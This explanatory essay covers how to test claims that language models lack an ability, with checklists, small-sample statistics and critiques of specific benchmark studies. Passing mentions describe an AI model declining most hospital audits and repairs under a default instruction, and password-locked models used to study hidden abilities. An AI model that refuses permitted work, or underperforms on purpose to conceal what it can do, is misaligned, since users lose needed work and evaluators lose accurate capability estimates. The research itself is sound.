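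Better elicitation also cannot raise a score much once a test is too easy, as several were for GPT-6 Astra. In May 2026, METR warned that estimates above 16 hours were unreliable with the tasks it had then. METR's *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty et al., November 2026) reported that abilities useful for AI research were also becoming harder to measure.

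Password-locked models can help estimate how far a measured lower bound falls below a model's true ability. An evaluator could lock a copy of a model, run the usual elicitation on it, and compare the result with the score when the password is present. If the procedure recovered only half of the known ability, its failure to find another ability would be poor evidence that the ability was absent. Success would be less conclusive, since a deliberately trained lock may be easier to undo than a natural failure. Greenblatt and colleagues and Taylor and colleagues both warn of this, partly because the model has already been trained to give the good answers and elicitation only has to restore them.

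## How to check a new report that models cannot do something

A failed test is evidence about an ability only if the test measures that ability, a property researchers call *construct validity*. In *Measuring what Matters*, Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025) had 29 experts review 445 language model benchmarks from leading conferences. Only 53 per cent of the papers gave evidence that their benchmark measured what it was supposed to measure, and 16 per cent used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results. Readers of a new report can rarely repeat the experiment, but they can usually tell from the paper which of the following checks the researchers made.

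### Eight checks

The list starts with problems that can make a result meaningless and moves on to those that limit how widely it applies.

1. Confirm that every item has a solution and that the scoring is right. Solve a sample, and read some of the answers that lost marks. A failure counts only if a correct answer existed and would have scored, unlike in the River Crossing puzzles with six or more pairs.
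2. Test the component facts and skills separately. Count a failure to combine them only where the model has them all. In the mixed two-hop experiment, Llama knew only about 65 per cent of the real facts.
3. Run a positive control that leaves out only the difficulty in question. The models that knew about Russ and Hay passed theirs when they could write out the middle step.
4. Change one feature of the setup at a time. The failure should survive changes that have nothing to do with the ability. The new instructions that ended GPT-6 Astra's refusals changed several things at once, so nobody knows which one mattered.
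5. Allow more tokens, another reply format and tools. If one of these removes the failure, it was a limit of the setup, like the thinking mode that kept Qwen from finishing its maths answers.
6. Repeat the test with natural material. The failure should also appear with facts or tasks from ordinary training, as the reversal curse did with the parents of real celebrities.
7. Test larger and newer models. A claim about language models in general needs a failure that the best current models share, and silent two-hop reasoning improved greatly between GPT-4 and GPT-6 Astra.
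8. After every fix, make sure that shortcuts are still blocked. A higher score counts only if the model could not have guessed, copied or remembered the answer. Multiple-choice versions of reversed questions fail this check.

Faulty questions are common even in carefully made tests. Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026), in *Humanity's First Exam*, describe a test of questions that are easy for people. They started with 251 groups of related questions that most of their human volunteers could solve, then discarded 115 because of ambiguous wording, wrong reference answers, unreliable automatic grading or similar faults.

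Component skills can be hard to spot. Millière and Rathkopf describe a dispute about analogies between strings of letters, which models had solved as well as people. Lewis and Mitchell found that models did worse when the puzzles used a shuffled alphabet, and concluded that they had no general ability to draw analogies. Webb and colleagues replied that the shuffled version requires counting positions in the alphabet, which the models did badly without a tool. A comparison can also mislead if people and models are prepared differently. In one, people did better than models on sentences with deeply nested clauses, but only the people had received instructions, training and feedback. When Lampinen put a few examples in the prompts, the models did at least as well as the people.

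Researchers also tend to overlook newer models. Bowman noted that BERT, a much-studied model from 2018, scored slightly below chance on a test of common sense. DeBERTa, a similar model from 2020, scored 96 per cent, and researchers could have analysed it with the same methods.

### How many questions a failure needs

A model that answers each of n independent questions correctly with probability p fails them all with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this to 0.05 gives the highest success rate that is still compatible with the failures at 95 per cent confidence:

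p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n).

If a model gets none of 243 questions right, its true success rate is probably below 1.2 per cent. With 20 questions the limit is 14 per cent, and with five it is 45 per cent, so a model that fails all five might still succeed on nearly half of such questions.

The usual error bar hides this uncertainty. The standard error of a score s on n questions is √(s(1 − s)/n), which is zero when every answer is wrong. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, recommend other methods, such as the Wilson interval, for tests with fewer than a few hundred questions. In their simulations with 100 questions, the usual 95 per cent intervals contained the true score only 92.5 per cent of the time.

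These calculations apply only to the model tested and to questions like the ones in the test. The 243 held-out chains in the experiment with Russ and Hay can put a tight limit on what one fine-tuned model could do with invented marriages, but adding more chains would not extend that limit to a model trained on different data.

Asking the same question again adds less information than asking a new one. In one group of four related questions in *Humanity's First Exam*, 15 of the 18 models failed the same question, and 78 of its 108 answers were wrong. The other three questions used the same logic, but only 11 of their 324 answers were wrong. Someone who had repeatedly asked only the question that most models failed would have badly underrated them.

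Survey researchers measure this loss of information with the *design effect*, which *GYROval* (2026) applies to language models:

design effect = 1 + ρ(m − 1).

Here m is the number of answers to each question and ρ is the correlation between them. With ten answers to each of five questions and a correlation of 0.5, the design effect is 5.5, so the 50 answers carry about as much information as nine independent ones. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, recommends averaging the answers to each question, then calculating the standard error across questions. Repeated answers still help show whether a model fails a question every time or only occasionally.

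### Sums written as sentences

In December 2025, de Leeuw, Nahon and colleagues reported in *Semantic Deception* that reasoning models could fail at simple addition. They replaced the digits, the plus sign and the equals sign with other symbols and gave the model a table of what each one meant. In one prompt, "what is the capital of France , answer in one word" stood for "34825 + 6071 =". "What" meant 3, "is" meant 4, "France" was the plus sign and "word" was the equals sign. The model could give the sum in digits or in the new symbols.

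The researchers used five sums and wrote each in five ways, from random strings of letters to a question with a one-word answer. They tested four models and collected ten answers to each prompt, so every figure in the table comes from 50 answers to five prompts.

| Correct sums when the symbols formed | GPT-4o | o1 | DeepSeek-V3 | DeepSeek-R1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random strings of letters | 94% | 100% | 100% | 96% |
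| Unrelated words | 90% | 100% | 100% | 90% |
| A statement | 82% | 100% | 100% | 82% |
| A request for a longer text | 60% | 100% | 94% | 60% |
| A question with a one-word answer | 40% | 94% | 88% | 40% |

Only the two reasoning models, o1 and R1, ever responded to the sentence instead of solving the sum. De Leeuw and colleagues suggest that repeating the misleading words in a chain of thought could make them more distracting. They conclude that language models have no genuine ability to reason and rely on statistical associations from training.

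All the prompts have solutions, and o1 found nearly all of them. The scoring is harder to judge. GPT-4o and R1 have identical scores in four of the five rows, which the paper doesn't explain. This may be a coincidence, but one of the statistical tables is also wrong. It lists GPT-4o and V3 as having the same results on unrelated words, where they scored 90 and 100 per cent. In the sentence about France, the comma stands for 6, so the answer in the new symbols should end with a comma, but the paper's example leaves it out. The team has published its data and code, so others can check whether such errors affected the scores.

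The random letters serve as a positive control. All four models did well with them, so they could translate the symbols and add the numbers. But the team did not test the two skills separately with the misleading sentences, so we don't know which one failed. In a single trial, a newer model, o3, gave the sum in the France example as 9496 instead of 40896. Because 9496 is exactly 3425 + 6071, the model seems to have dropped the 8 from 34825 while translating and then added correctly. The paper, however, treats the error as a failure to add.

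The experiment's weakest point is that it changes more than one feature at a time. The random letters and unrelated words include no punctuation, while in many of the sentences a comma, full stop or question mark stands for a digit or the equals sign. Two of the five questions include "answer in one word", which a model could take as an instruction about its reply. Another question ends with "three six nine", where "three" means 0, "six" means 4 and "nine" is the equals sign. Errors on that prompt may come from the conflicting number words rather than from a tendency to answer the question.

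De Leeuw and colleagues acknowledge that punctuation and the phrase "answer in one word" may have affected the scores. They reply that scores still differed significantly between requests for a longer text and questions with a one-word answer. But only the one-word questions contain the phrase, so this comparison doesn't rule out its effect.

They used one prompt template, default settings and no tools, so we don't know whether models would still fail if they had to write out the digits first, or if the prompt put the coded sum in quotation marks. V3 writes out its steps by default and did much better than GPT-4o, so an obvious test would be to ask GPT-4o to write out its steps too. The team suspects that models would not know when to use a calculator, but did not try giving them one. They also did not test a natural version of the task, such as following a computer program with misleading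 variable names.

The test blocks shortcuts well, because the models can't have memorised the coded sums and had almost no chance of guessing a total of four to six digits.

The general conclusion fails when the models are compared, because o1 gave the right total in 247 of 250 answers. In the other three, it answered the question instead of giving the sum. All four models were also about a year old when the paper appeared. *Humanity's First Exam* includes questions that require following rules for symbols while ignoring their meaning. These questions are not the same as the paper's test, but they belong to a broader category of maths and algorithms in which GPT-6.2 Astra was almost perfect.

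Finally, each row contains only five different prompts. GPT-4o's 40 per cent in the last row could mean that it always got two of them right and never the other three. De Leeuw and colleagues appear to ignore this in their t-tests. They report a p-value of 0.083 for o1's three errors, which is what a t-test gives if all 50 answers are treated as independent. Even if accuracy fell on all five prompts, a two-sided sign test would give a p-value of 0.06, above the usual threshold of 0.05.

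GPT-4o's score falls at every step from random letters to questions, across 25 different prompts. This is stronger evidence than any single comparison, and it makes it likely that the misleading sentences did harm GPT-4o. But if o1 would count as only imitating reasoning even with a perfect score, then low scores on the same test are not evidence that reasoning is missing. The experiment supports a narrower claim, that some models of 2024 made more mistakes when the symbols they had to translate formed a meaningful sentence.

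### Best performance and reliability

De Leeuw and colleagues could also reply that a dependable system should never answer "Paris" when asked for a sum, not even three times in 50. That is a claim about reliability. Researchers testing whether a model has an ability look for its best performance, and a few genuine successes can be enough, but someone who has to depend on the model needs to know how often it fails.

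*Humanity's First Exam* measures both. It has 544 questions in 136 families, each consisting of one question and three close variants. In one family, the model has to name the colours of certain letters in a picture. Kelly and colleagues collected six answers to each question. If c of the six are correct, the chance that four of them chosen at random are all correct is

C(c, 4) / C(6, 4),

where C(c, 4) is the number of ways to choose four answers from c. Multiplying this figure across the four questions gives the family's score for consistency. A model that gets five out of six right on every question scores 83 per cent on a single try, but only 33 per cent for four correct answers to one question and about 1 per cent for all 16 answers in a family.

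| Model | One try | At least one of four tries | All four tries | All 16 tries in a family |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 97.8% | 97.9% | 97.5% | 92.4% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 96.8% | 97.9% | 95.6% | 85.8% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 93.4% | 95.3% | 91.5% | 73.7% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 68.7% | 83.6% | 52.6% | 18.6% |

The top five models scored 96 to 98 per cent on one try but averaged 86 per cent when all 16 answers had to be right. In every family, these five were almost certain to get at least one of the 16 right. Kelly and colleagues conclude that when leading models fail easy tasks, lack of ability is rarely the cause.

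That conclusion is a little generous, because a model can meet this standard by solving just one of the four questions. Astra scores nearly the same whether it needs at least one correct answer in four or all four, so it seldom gets a question right on one try and wrong on the next. Most of its lost points must come from about 11 questions that it fails almost every time, which suggests it can't yet solve them under these conditions. Flash-Lite's two scores are 31 points apart, so it is inconsistent.

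The scores also depend on how the team chose the questions. They kept a question only if a model they used during development had failed it at least once. Bowman warned about tests of this kind in 2021. Any model that ever makes a mistake would score zero on a test made entirely of its own mistakes, so the absolute score is a poor measure of its ability. The problem is smaller here because 16 of the 18 models came out after the team finished collecting questions, but Astra's 92 per cent still doesn't estimate how reliable it is on everyday questions.

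The results also don't show that people are more consistent than models. Four people answered one question from each family in the final test, and 91 per cent of their answers were right. If their errors were independent, people with that accuracy would get 16 answers in a row right only about a fifth of the time. Kelly and colleagues did not test people on the variants or ask them to repeat a question.

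When Gemini 4 Carbon used high instead of low reasoning effort, its consistency score on maths and algorithms rose from 55 to 98 per cent. On questions about images, it rose only from 67 to 70 per cent. The low maths score was mostly a result of the low-effort setting, but the weakness with images remained at high effort.

Which result matters depends on the decision. A regulator who wants to know whether a model could help someone build a weapon needs to know its best performance, because an attacker can try many prompts. A company that wants a model to process invoices needs to know how reliable it is at the settings its staff will use. A failure that a better prompt would fix still costs the company money if nobody there knows that prompt. A hospital that gave Astra only the default instruction from Liu and Yang's experiment would have seen it decline most of the audits and repairs, and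 had little reason to suspect that one more paragraph of instructions would change the result.
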